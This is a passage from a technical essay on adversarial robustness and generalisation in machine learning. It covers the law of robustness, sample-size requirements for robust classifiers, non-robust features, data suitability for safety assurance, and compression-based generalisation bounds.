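| Parameters | Order of the smallest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 |
| 6,000,000 | 2.8 |
| 47,040,000 | 1 |

A function with a Lipschitz constant of 28 can change from −1 to +1 over a distance of 2/28, or about 0.07, which is a twentieth of the typical distance between two inputs. With a constant of 1, the same change requires a distance of at least 2.

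These figures show how the bound scales and are not literal limits. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which multiplies the formula by ε/512, and the logarithmic factor lowers it further. With 60,000 parameters and ε at its maximum of 1, the bound is below 0.06. This is trivial because any function that equals +1 at one input and −1 at another 1.4 away has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4.

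The raw number of pixels also overstates the dimension, since digits fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for a smaller effective dimension, and they offer a comparison that they call highly speculative. In experiments by Madry and colleagues (2018), accuracy on attacked MNIST digits jumped from about 10% to about 90% when the networks reached around 200,000 parameters, and was about 95% at around 3 million. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 would put nd between 0.9 million and 9 million, which overlaps with the experimental range, though the jump came at a smaller network size. The comparison is also inexact because Madry and colleagues measured errors on new images under a limit on the change to each pixel, whereas the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance.

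For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke guessed an effective dimension about a hundredth of the raw size of an image. That gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while existing networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion. They raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet because the networks were too small. However, one estimate they cite puts the effective dimension at about 40, which gives 560 million parameters, and some of those networks were already that large. The predicted size depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure for this purpose.

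### A version for classifiers

The law limits the slope of a numerical output. This limit is not very informative for a classifier, because rescaling a score changes its Lipschitz constant without changing any labels. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the Lipschitz constant with class stability, S, the average margin over the data distribution. S depends only on where the decision boundary lies.

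Their theorem covers finite classes of N classifiers in which even the best has a true risk of at least ε, whether because the labels are noisy or because the class contains no perfect rule. Suppose that ln N is at least n, that the sample is large enough for ε and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. There are also mild conditions on the shape of the input space and the decision regions. With high probability, every classifier whose training error is at least ε below that best true risk then has

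S < (C/ε) × √(c ln N / (nd))

for some constant C, provided d is large. Since ln N plays the role of p, a model with about n parameters has an average margin of order 1/√d at most. An average margin of order 1 takes about nd parameters, as in the original law.

The proof uses the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive where the classifier outputs "yes" and negative where it outputs "no". Moving an input changes its signed distance by at most the distance moved. This function therefore has Lipschitz constant 1 for any classifier, however abruptly the labels change, so isoperimetry applies to it.

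The same fact limits what the theorem means in practice. For Gaussian inputs with d = 784 and variance 1/784, a plane through the centre has an average margin of about 0.03. The signed distance to the boundary barely varies across such inputs, so no classifier that labels half of them positive can have an average margin much larger than 1/28, however many parameters it has. An average margin of order 1 is possible only if the inputs form separate clusters and the boundary runs through the gaps between them. Von Berg and colleagues state that their framework extends to mixtures of such clusters.

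Infinite classes raise another difficulty, because two nearly identical parameter settings can produce opposite classifiers. The scores 0.001 × tanh(x) and −0.001 × tanh(x) never differ by more than 0.002, but they give opposite labels to every input except 0. For such classes, von Berg and colleagues use "normalized co-stability", the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. At each input, this ratio gives a distance within which the label is guaranteed not to change, so the average cannot exceed class stability. Normalized co-stability, too, can be large in an interpolating model only if p is of order nd.

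They then measured how stability changes with size. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and between 128 and 2,048 units per layer. On CIFAR-10 they also trained convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024. They trained each network until it classified at least 99% of its training examples correctly. They excluded the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network of width 128 because it did not reach 99% in 400 epochs (passes through the data). To estimate the margin of a test image, they ran several attacks with Euclidean radii from 0.01 to 2 and recorded the smallest change that altered the answer, or 2 if every attack failed. They repeated all of this with five random seeds.

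Class stability and normalized co-stability rose with width and then levelled off, in step with test accuracy. The usual measures based on the size of the weights did not track accuracy as closely. Class stability also rose with width in MNIST networks built from step functions, whose scores are discontinuous. In a separate test on artificial Gaussian data, stability fell in the widest networks once the variance was too high for the inputs to be well concentrated.

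These results fit the view that larger models are more stable, but they hardly test the threshold of nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The widest eight-layer network had about 36 million parameters, and stability had already begun to level off. A lower effective dimension could explain this, but then the threshold could be almost anywhere. The fully connected networks also reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Class stability includes the margins of wrong answers, so a network can be quite stable by this measure while its robust error is at least 50%.

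### Other assumptions about the inputs

The number of parameters the law requires depends heavily on the assumption of isoperimetry. If the inputs lie along a single line in a space of 784 dimensions, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can vary from −1 to +1 across them, so the proof fails. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption and allowed any distribution inside a ball of radius 1. They proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order ε√(n/p), without the factor √d. By this bound, a Lipschitz constant of order 1 requires only about n parameters.

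Wu and colleagues conclude that moderate overparameterisation may be enough on general data, noting that models with about a million parameters, far fewer than 154 million, can robustly fit CIFAR-10. A weaker lower bound allows for a smaller model but does not prove that one is enough, and the stronger bound still holds for data that satisfy isoperimetry.

Their other theorem gives a lower bound on steepness, of order εn^(1/d), for every function that fits below the noise level. As a sample grows, its inputs crowd together in the ball, and noise gives close neighbours different labels. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 3 if the dimension is 10 but only 1.01 if it is 784, so crowding matters only when the dimension is low or the sample is enormous. In those cases, a larger sample forces an interpolating model to be steeper, and adding parameters cannot prevent this. This is a problem for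 both the view that recommends more examples and the view that recommends more capacity.

Peter studied an intermediate case, in which a smooth function still stays close to its average but large deviations are more common than under isoperimetry. The probability of a deviation t falls like e^(−t), as it does for inputs drawn from Laplace distributions, instead of e^(−t²). Peter proved that the original bound still holds, with the same constant, as long as Q is at most 61n, where Q is roughly the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor. In more than 61 dimensions, a model with nd parameters exceeds that limit. Beyond the limit, the bound is of order n√d/Q, which falls to 1 at about n√d parameters. For MNIST, that would be 1.7 million parameters instead of 47 million.

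Peter also constructed data for which this weaker bound is tight up to a constant, so the loss is not just an artefact of the proof. But the construction gives each candidate function its own coordinate, which makes the dimension exponential in Q. It is an open problem whether the weaker bound can also be tight in a realistic number of dimensions.

### Smooth interpolation and errors on new inputs

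A low Lipschitz constant does not by itself make an interpolating model useful. A construction that Bubeck and Sellke use to prove that nd parameters can be enough for smooth interpolation illustrates this. It places a smooth bump at each training input, with height equal to the input's label, that falls to zero at a distance of 1. Storing every input and label takes n(d + 1) numbers. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so the bumps do not interfere at the training inputs, and their sum fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. For the same reason, a new input is almost always more than 1 away from every training input, so the function outputs zero there regardless of the true label.

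Bubeck and Sellke described the relation between their law and robust error on new examples as a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took it up with a short calculation. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving an input by up to ρ changes its output by at most Lρ. Its average squared error on attacked training examples is therefore at most

(√(training error) + Lρ)²

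On new examples, the error under attack is at least σ², because noise causes that much error even without an attack. If σ² = 0.36, the training error is 0.09, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the error under attack is at most (0.3 + 0.1)² = 0.16 on the training set and at least 0.36 on new data. So a smooth model that fits noise looks more robust on its training set than it is. Fitting the noise causes this gap, and smoothness makes the gap easier to prove because it keeps the error low near each training input.

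More and colleagues used this gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary data. The bound is of order n^(1/d), the same as that of Wu and colleagues. When More and colleagues restricted the analysis to functions with small error, the bound also depended on the size of the perturbations. None of this shows that more parameters reduce robust error on new inputs, which is what an engineer would want to know.

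### Avoiding the law, and obeying it without benefit

The law applies only to models that fit noisy labels more closely than the noise level. If the labels have no noise, a small class may contain a smooth function that fits them all, and the theorem gives no bound. Few MNIST labels are wrong, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest counting as noise the few per cent of hard digits that reasonably good models get wrong. They believe some version of the law holds without noise, but proving it would require an analysis of how training chooses a function.

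The law also doesn't apply to a model that leaves the noise unfitted, as the least-squares line did in the earlier example of five measurements. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could remove the need for a large model, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) as confirmation. The capacity view leads to the same recommendation. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about whether a model should interpolate. The law counts against a small class only if the model must interpolate, because the class then leaves only steep functions.

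Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the bound, because the bound holds for every function in the small class, no matter how it was found. Setting all but s of a large network's p weights to zero does not help much either, because the bound then depends on s and only logarithmically on p.

Under these assumptions, a smooth fit requires enough parameters, but having enough does not guarantee one. A larger class contains smooth interpolating functions that a smaller one lacks, but training may still produce a steep one. Some classes provide no robust fit at any size. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied random-features models, in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the output layer is trained. Peter reports that these models remained non-robust by their measure of sensitivity however many parameters they had. Models based on the neural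 tangent kernel, which approximates the training of all layers in a very wide network, did become robust at about nd parameters if their activation function was even (the same for x and −x). Since both kinds of model can be equally large, the difference must come from which functions the architecture and training make available.

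## The view that the sample falls short

A sample can contain enough information to classify ordinary inputs but too little to classify attacked ones. Then no hypothesis class, small or large, will yield a robust model, and the designer needs more or better data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that this happens even in a very simple task.

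### Two clusters in many dimensions

The inputs in this task form two round clusters in d dimensions. A fair coin determines the label y, which is +1 or −1. The input is y × θ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each feature. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The learner does not know θ. Schmidt and colleagues set σ to a constant times d^(1/4), which makes any single feature nearly useless for predicting the label.

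One example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example's input by its label, uses the result as a weight vector, and classifies new inputs by the sign of their weighted sum. Suppose d = 10,000, every feature of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. For a new input labelled +1, the weighted sum averages 10,000, and noise gives it a standard deviation of about 2,600. The sum has to fall almost four standard deviations below its average to change sign, which happens on about one input in 20,000.

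The same rule fails under attack. Each weight is the correct ±1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5, so the absolute weights sum to about 40,700. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.25 can lower the score by a quarter of that, or about 10,200. This cancels the average score of 10,000, so the robust error is about a half. A robust linear rule exists, but one example is not enough to find it. With θ itself as the weight vector, the attack would only lower the average score from 10,000 to 7,500, and because the score's standard deviation is 500, the rule would almost never be wrong.

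If the learner averages over n examples, the noise in each weight shrinks by a factor of √n. Four examples reduce the robust error in this task to about 0.03%. But the number needed grows with the dimension. With a hundred million features and σ = 50, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but the rule averaged over a hundred examples is wrong on about three-quarters of attacked inputs. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, where ε is at most ¼, on the order of ε²√d examples are enough to make this rule robust. If ε is below ¼ × d^(−1/4), one example is enough for robustness too.

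Their main theorem is that no other method can do much better. Let σ be a suitable constant times d^(1/4), and let the features of θ be independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Every learning algorithm then has an expected robust error of at least ½ × (1 − 1/d) if

n ≤ c ε²√d / log d

for some constant c. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a robust error of ½, so with this few examples learning is practically useless against the attack.

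The proof rests on what anyone could know about new inputs after seeing the sample. The best estimate of θ is a shrunken average, z. Given the sample, new inputs labelled +1 are centred at z and those labelled −1 at −z, with the same spread. If no feature of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from every +1 input and add z to every −1 input. Both groups are then centred at zero, and no function can tell them apart. With a hundred million features, σ = 50 and ε = 0.25, this attack almost always works against a learner with four examples. The averaging rule needs a little over a hundred examples, and the logarithm in the theorem accounts for most of the difference.

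Because z depends only on the sample, the same perturbation fools every model trained on that sample. This is a second explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models.

The theorem holds for any hypothesis class, including the linear one that contains the best rule. But it averages over all possible values of θ, so a method can beat the bound if it has correct prior information about the task. Schmidt and colleagues mention the convolutional layers of image networks as one source. Real images may also be less noisy than the theorem assumes. The result therefore doesn't rule out gains from a smaller class, provided the restriction reflects something true about the data.

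### A task where the class is at fault

Schmidt and colleagues contrast the clusters with a task in which every feature is either +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite patterns of these values, and each feature of an input matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. Suppose d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, so 60% of features match. If the learner uses a single example as its weight vector, the score of a new input averages 400 with noise of about 100, so ordinary errors are very rare.

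An attacker can cancel that score by changing every feature by 0.04. Even if the learner knew the pattern exactly, the average score would be 2,000, and a change of 0.2 per feature would still cancel it. Linear rules are therefore inherently brittle here. To get even the limited robustness possible, a linear learner needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, as in the cluster task.

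A slightly non-linear rule avoids the problem by rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before computing the weighted sum. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for this class of rules to reach a robust error of at most 1%, whereas linear rules need a larger sample to be robust.

The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed far fewer training digits to reach a given robust accuracy. With no other change to the network or its training, robustness to changes of 0.1 per pixel was close to the best then published. The original network could have learned the same thresholds, so the replacement only reduced its capacity. This supports the case for small classes, but the restriction worked because it suited the digits. Thresholding made no significant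 difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

### Experiments with fewer and more images

To train robust networks, Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training, which searches each training image's perturbation set for the version with the highest loss and trains on that version. Their MNIST network reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10 they found the wide gap in accuracy between attacked training and test images that Yin and colleagues also cite, although the network scored about 87% on unaltered test images.

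They then trained on progressively larger subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers. For each subset they kept the best result over several network sizes and training perturbations, so the curves would reflect the data more than any one model. Reaching a given accuracy took many more training images under attack than without an attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. They suggested that CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

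*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 500,000 extra images from the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. The extra images had no usable labels, so Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used its predictions as labels, and then trained a robust network on both sets of images. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

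| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust training, with 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training, with 500,000 extra images | 96.4% | 0% |

The extra images raised robust accuracy by seven points, but only with robust training. The network trained on the same images in the ordinary way had the best ordinary accuracy, but the attack succeeded against it every time.

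Extra images helped almost as much without labels as with them. On SVHN, training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% accuracy under a weaker attack. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with their labels raised it to 86.4%. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment that started from 4,000 labelled images, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones did. One reason is that robustness mostly requires a model's prediction to stay the same around each input, and a model can be trained to do this without labels.

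The returns from extra images diminished. The first 100,000 gave Carmon and colleagues about half of the total gain, although they warned that tuning problems made the trend hard to judge. Not all the extra images had to be relevant, since there were still noticeable gains when half of them were random pictures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) describes settings where images from outside the task's domain help more than images from within it.

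Later work replaced collected images with generated ones. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, build on a 2023 method that trains robust networks on 1 million to 50 million images from a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. They also trained the classifier to match the generator's internal representations, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.31% to 67.86%. They tested against a stronger set of attacks than Carmon and colleagues, so progress since 2019 is greater than the difference from Carmon's 62.5%.

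The success of generated images complicates the claim that CIFAR-10 is too small. The recipe's generator learned only from CIFAR-10, so it can't add facts about the world that are missing from those 50,000 images. The images must have contained information about robustness that adversarial training on its own failed to extract. The generator's design may also supply useful assumptions about what pictures look like, and correct assumptions are one way to avoid the lower bound. Training on more images still helps in practice, but this gain doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is too small for every method.

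Scale alone has done little to make models robust to larger, visible changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured each model's attack success rate, the share of correct answers overturned by changes that included geometric masks, inserted objects, image corruptions and different artistic styles. On average, this rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with a tenfold increase in model size. These are correlations across existing models, and the larger models also tended to have more data. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully curated collection and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as much data from the web came close but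 did not match it.

Zimmerli and colleagues also cite a study of the small-perturbation attacks on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy rose with data and model size but levelled off near 90%. Some of the remaining errors came from attacks that changed an image so much that people misread it too. More data can't remove these errors, because the original label no longer fits the image.

### Fragile features that predict the label

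More data of the same kind will not help if the brittle rule is also the most accurate one. Suppose each input has two features with independent Gaussian noise. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The most accurate rule weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 250. This rule is almost never wrong on unaltered inputs. Its score favors the correct label by 1 + 25 = 26 on average, but an attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can move the score 50.2 in the other direction, so the rule is almost always wrong under attack. A rule that uses only the first feature is wrong on 16% of unaltered inputs and 21% of attacked ones.

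In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that image collections contain many features like the second one. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an allowed perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training for accuracy does not penalize the use of non-robust features, and networks trained on separate samples will tend to learn the same ones. This would explain why attacks transfer even between such networks.

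Their main experiment tested whether the perturbations in adversarial examples carry information about real images. They took a training image, say of a dog, and chose a new label, say "cat". They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then stored it with the new label. People still saw a dog, so every label in the new training set looked wrong. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels. In one version they chose each new label at random, and in the other they gave every class a fixed replacement.

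| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed labels is the harder test, because every visible feature in its training set is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned only what people can see would classify every dog as a cat. The altered images must therefore have contained faint features of real cats.

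Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove fragile features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until both produced the same response in the last hidden layer of a robust network. Ordinary training on the altered images gave a network with good accuracy on the original test set, both with and without attacks. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to alter the images, the resulting network had almost no robustness. The images made with the robust network contain less information than the original data, so here robustness came from removing information from the sample.

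Goh (2019) objected in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the random-label result could have another explanation. An attack that pushes an image slightly towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen visible, robust cat features, and a network could learn from those. Goh trained a linear model on only provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels, so such leakage does occur. With the fixed labels it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage can't explain that result.

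*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran built attacks that fooled one network but not ten others. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, while a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on these examples, with every label shifted to the next class, scored only 2.5% on the original test set. It had learned to match the visible features to the shifted labels, so it had learned nothing about real images from the perturbations.

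In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that overfitting and other faults in a model can also produce adversarial examples, and said they had never meant to blame the dataset alone. But they maintained that a model without these faults would still be brittle if it relied on fragile features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's attacks did not transfer between models and that models learned nothing from training on them, which fits their account of transfer.

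Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how useful the fragile features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they found that these features lose most of their usefulness under other kinds of training, such as filling in masked parts of an image. They regard the features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. They also found that networks trained on the robust features without labels remained largely brittle under strong attacks, so cleaning the data is not always enough.

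The fixed-label experiment is good evidence that ordinary networks can learn fragile features that predict real labels, but it doesn't measure how much of the networks' brittleness comes from those features. The results of Carmon and colleagues fit both views. Half a million extra images did not make ordinarily trained networks more robust, as Ilyas and colleagues would predict, but the images did help once the training objective penalised reliance on fragile features, as Schmidt and colleagues would predict.

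### Four tests of a suitable sample

Besides having enough images for the hypothesis class, a sample should cover the conditions of use, have accurate labels, and be independent of the test data. A sample that meets all four requirements can still contain fragile features, but missing any of them causes or hides brittle predictions, unreliable confidence, or both.

A designer can check whether the sample is large enough for the hypothesis class by training on nested subsets, as Schmidt and colleagues did, and plotting test error against the number of examples. If the curve is still falling at the full sample size, more data would help. The designer should also plot robust error and calibration error, since good robust accuracy on SVHN took far more examples than good ordinary accuracy. Rules that tie the sample size to the number of parameters are a poor substitute, because parameter count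 doesn't measure capacity well. A sample that is too small can cause both brittle predictions and unreliable confidence. It leaves the robust rule undetermined, and a flexible class can separate it perfectly, which pushes confidence towards 1.

**Coverage of the conditions of use.** The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats training data as the specification of a learned component, and recommends that engineers write down requirements for the data before collecting them. To check coverage, engineers can list the conditions the system will meet, count the examples of each, and measure the error rate for each. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If a tenth of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, the measured miss rate is 1.9%, but if 40% of those in actual use appear at night, the detector will miss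 4.6%.

Poor coverage also makes confidence unreliable, even for a model that was perfectly calibrated on its sample. Suppose that 80% of good mangoes and 20% of bad ones are soft, and that half of all summer mangoes are good. A soft summer mango is then good with probability 0.8, and a model trained in summer learns to report that confidence. In winter, only 20 mangoes in 100 are good. Sixteen of the 20 good mangoes and 16 of the 80 bad ones are soft, so a soft mango is good only half the time, but the model still reports 0.8. For this reason, the National Academies call for calibration to the conditions after deployment. Gaps in coverage can also cause brittleness, since a training sample without fog provides no evidence that fog should leave the model's answer unchanged.

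**Label accuracy.** Several people can independently relabel a random part of the sample. If they find 30 errors in 1,000 labels, the error rate is about 3%, give or take one percentage point. Wrong labels cause brittleness mainly when the model fits them. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but changes of 0.01 made the network misclassify almost every test image.

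A model that does not fit the labelling errors can be underconfident instead. If annotators flip 10% of the labels in an otherwise clear-cut task, a well-fitted model will assign 0.9 confidence to answers that are always right. Its calibration error would be zero on a test set with the same errors, so the designer has to correct the test labels to notice the problem. Restoring the true labels on SVHN had only a small effect, which suggests that robust training can tolerate some labelling mistakes.

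**Independence of training and test data.** Designers can search for near copies across the two sets, as Carmon and colleagues did when they removed extra images that were close to CIFAR-10's test set. Splitting the data by source is safer, so that all frames from one drive or all scans of one patient end up on the same side. Overlap hides brittleness and over-confidence, though it doesn't cause them. Suppose a fifth of the test images are near copies of training images, and a model gets all of those right but only 80% of the rest. Its measured accuracy is 84%. If its confidence is 0.84 on every image, it looks perfectly calibrated, yet on new images it is over-confident by 0.04. Dependence within the training set makes the sample effectively smaller. Ten thousand video frames from a hundred short clips may carry little more information than a hundred independent examples.

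### Matching the data to the task and the model

Safety engineers have to argue that a sample is suitable before they can rely on the model. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, analyse how to do this in an assurance argument, a structured case that a system is acceptably safe. They hold that a model performs best when three things match: the complexity of the task, the expressiveness of the model, and the complexity that the trained model achieves. They measure a task's complexity by the number of examples needed to learn it. They also warn that real samples often violate the assumptions of learning theory, such as independence and an unchanging distribution, and that a network's reported probabilities may then differ from its chance of being right.

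Burton and Herd write that a highly complex model "and/or too much data" may overfit on a simple task. They also write that on a complex task, a simple model or too little data may cause bias, meaning that the model misses real patterns. Their claims about models are standard, but those about data are nearly the opposite of what the theory implies. In the uniform convergence bound, the gap between training error and true risk shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so more independent examples from the same distribution reduce overfitting. For example, fitting a quartic curve to a hundred times as many noisy measurements of a constant, spread over the same range, would reduce its typical error just outside that range by a factor of ten. Statistical bias arises when the hypothesis class contains no good function, and more data can't remove it.

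Adding data can sometimes hurt a model. Without a penalty on the weights, test error can rise for a while as the number of examples approaches the number of parameters. Wu and colleagues proved that a larger noisy sample can also force an interpolating model to be steeper. Extra data can also do harm if they are mislabelled or come from the wrong conditions. But a large, suitable sample does not generally cause overfitting, and discarding good data to suit a simple task would usually make the model worse.

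Two claims about data in their assurance argument are more useful. Claim G3.1 is that the datasets are a suitable selection from everything the system may encounter. To support it, engineers have to show that the data cover the input space, come from suitable places, include conditions known to trigger failures, and keep training and verification data independent. Claim G3.2 is that the labels and other metadata are accurate enough, including after automatic processing. Simulated images make G3.2 easier to support, because the contents of each image are known from the simulation, but they make G3.1 harder to support, because simulated scenes may differ from real ones in ways that nobody notices.

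Article 10 of the EU's AI Act imposes similar requirements on providers of high-risk systems. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must assess how much data they need, look for biases and gaps, and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. The article sets no numerical thresholds. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

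## The view that what training selects matters more than the size of the class

On this view, a very flexible class does no harm if training tends to select its simple members. The view was strongly influenced by an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), who replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. Ordinary neural networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks predicted the labels of new images well, and they did nearly as well without weight decay and similar controls.

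Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the fitting of random labels poses a difficulty for the capacity view. A training procedure confined to a low-capacity part of the class could not have fitted those labels. This counts against a possible reply from the view's defenders, that effective capacity is low because training reaches only a small part of a large class.

### How a model can fit noise harmlessly

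Benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy labels exactly but still predicts well, can happen even in a linear model. Suppose each label equals one strong feature, which is +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each input also has 10,000 weak features unrelated to the label, each +0.01 or −0.01 at random. With 100 examples, infinitely many settings of the 10,001 weights fit every label exactly.

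The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent finds it if all the weights start at zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights never grow in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs.

In this solution, the strong feature gets a weight of about 0.99, close to the correct value of 1. The weak features get weights of around 0.05 each and fit the noise. On a training input, their contributions add up to exactly that example's noise, so the model has memorised it. On a new input, the weak features have different signs and their contributions mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.05, a tenth of the noise.

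This works only if there are many more weights than examples. If two examples have features (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), and both have the true label 1, only the weights (1, 0) fit them. If noise raises the second label to 1.1, only (2, −1) fits, so an error of 0.1 moves the weights by a distance of 1.4. With a third feature that is 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, many settings of the weights fit, and the same error moves the minimum-norm one by only 0.06.

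As a hypothesis class grows, test error can fall, rise to a peak where the class is just large enough to interpolate the training data, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the pattern to at least 1989 and reproduces it with both a linear model and an image network. It also finds that the number of parameters that the data determine falls during the second descent, so in that sense the larger models are simpler. Curth and colleagues (2023) found that for several older methods, counting effective parameters instead of raw ones turns the double-descent curve back into the single U-shaped curve that the capacity view predicts. Their analysis did not cover deep networks.

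Wilson recommends a large class with a "soft inductive bias", a preference among functions that rules none of them out. One example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, so that it uses high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. In Wilson's tests on three problems of different complexity, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 at every sample size.

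### A bound based on weights instead of class size

The bound for finite classes charges every function the same price, the logarithm of the size of the class. Wilson uses an older bound that charges each function separately. Before seeing the data, one gives every function h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one function's true risk exceeds its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Each function now gets its own t, chosen so that

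e^(−2nt²) = P(h) × δ

By the union bound, the probability that any function exceeds its allowance is at most the sum of these terms, which is at most δ. Solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

true risk − training error ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The size of the class has dropped out. It returns only if all the weights are equal, since P(h) is then 1/|H|.

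A common choice is to give a function the weight 2^(−b) if its description in some fixed code takes b bits. (No description may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.) With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives these values:

| Length of description | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.027 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.083 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 166,000 bits | above 1, so no guarantee |

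All of these functions can belong to the same class. The last row is roughly what it takes to memorise 50,000 random labels from ten categories, at about 3.3 bits each. The bound gives no guarantee for a network that has memorised random labels, but a good one for a simple function from the same class. The VC dimension is the same for both because it describes the whole class.

For a real network, the description is the compressed file. A million weights of 32 bits each take 32 million bits, so the bound is useful only if the network compresses very well. Some networks do compress that well. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who proved with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

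Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds do not explain why networks predict well. A function with a short description in one code can have a long one in another, and the theorem holds for both codes. Whether any function with a short description fits the data depends on the data and the code, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that one will. The classical argument for small classes shows that training error stays close to true risk without assuming that such a function exists. That assumption may also hold only in some fields. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity preference of standard networks suits images but not tabular data.

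This is a fair criticism of the explanation, but it doesn't affect the guarantee. If an engineer chooses the code in advance, then measures the training error and the file size, the bound holds even if no one knows why the file is small.

### Where the preference for simple functions comes from

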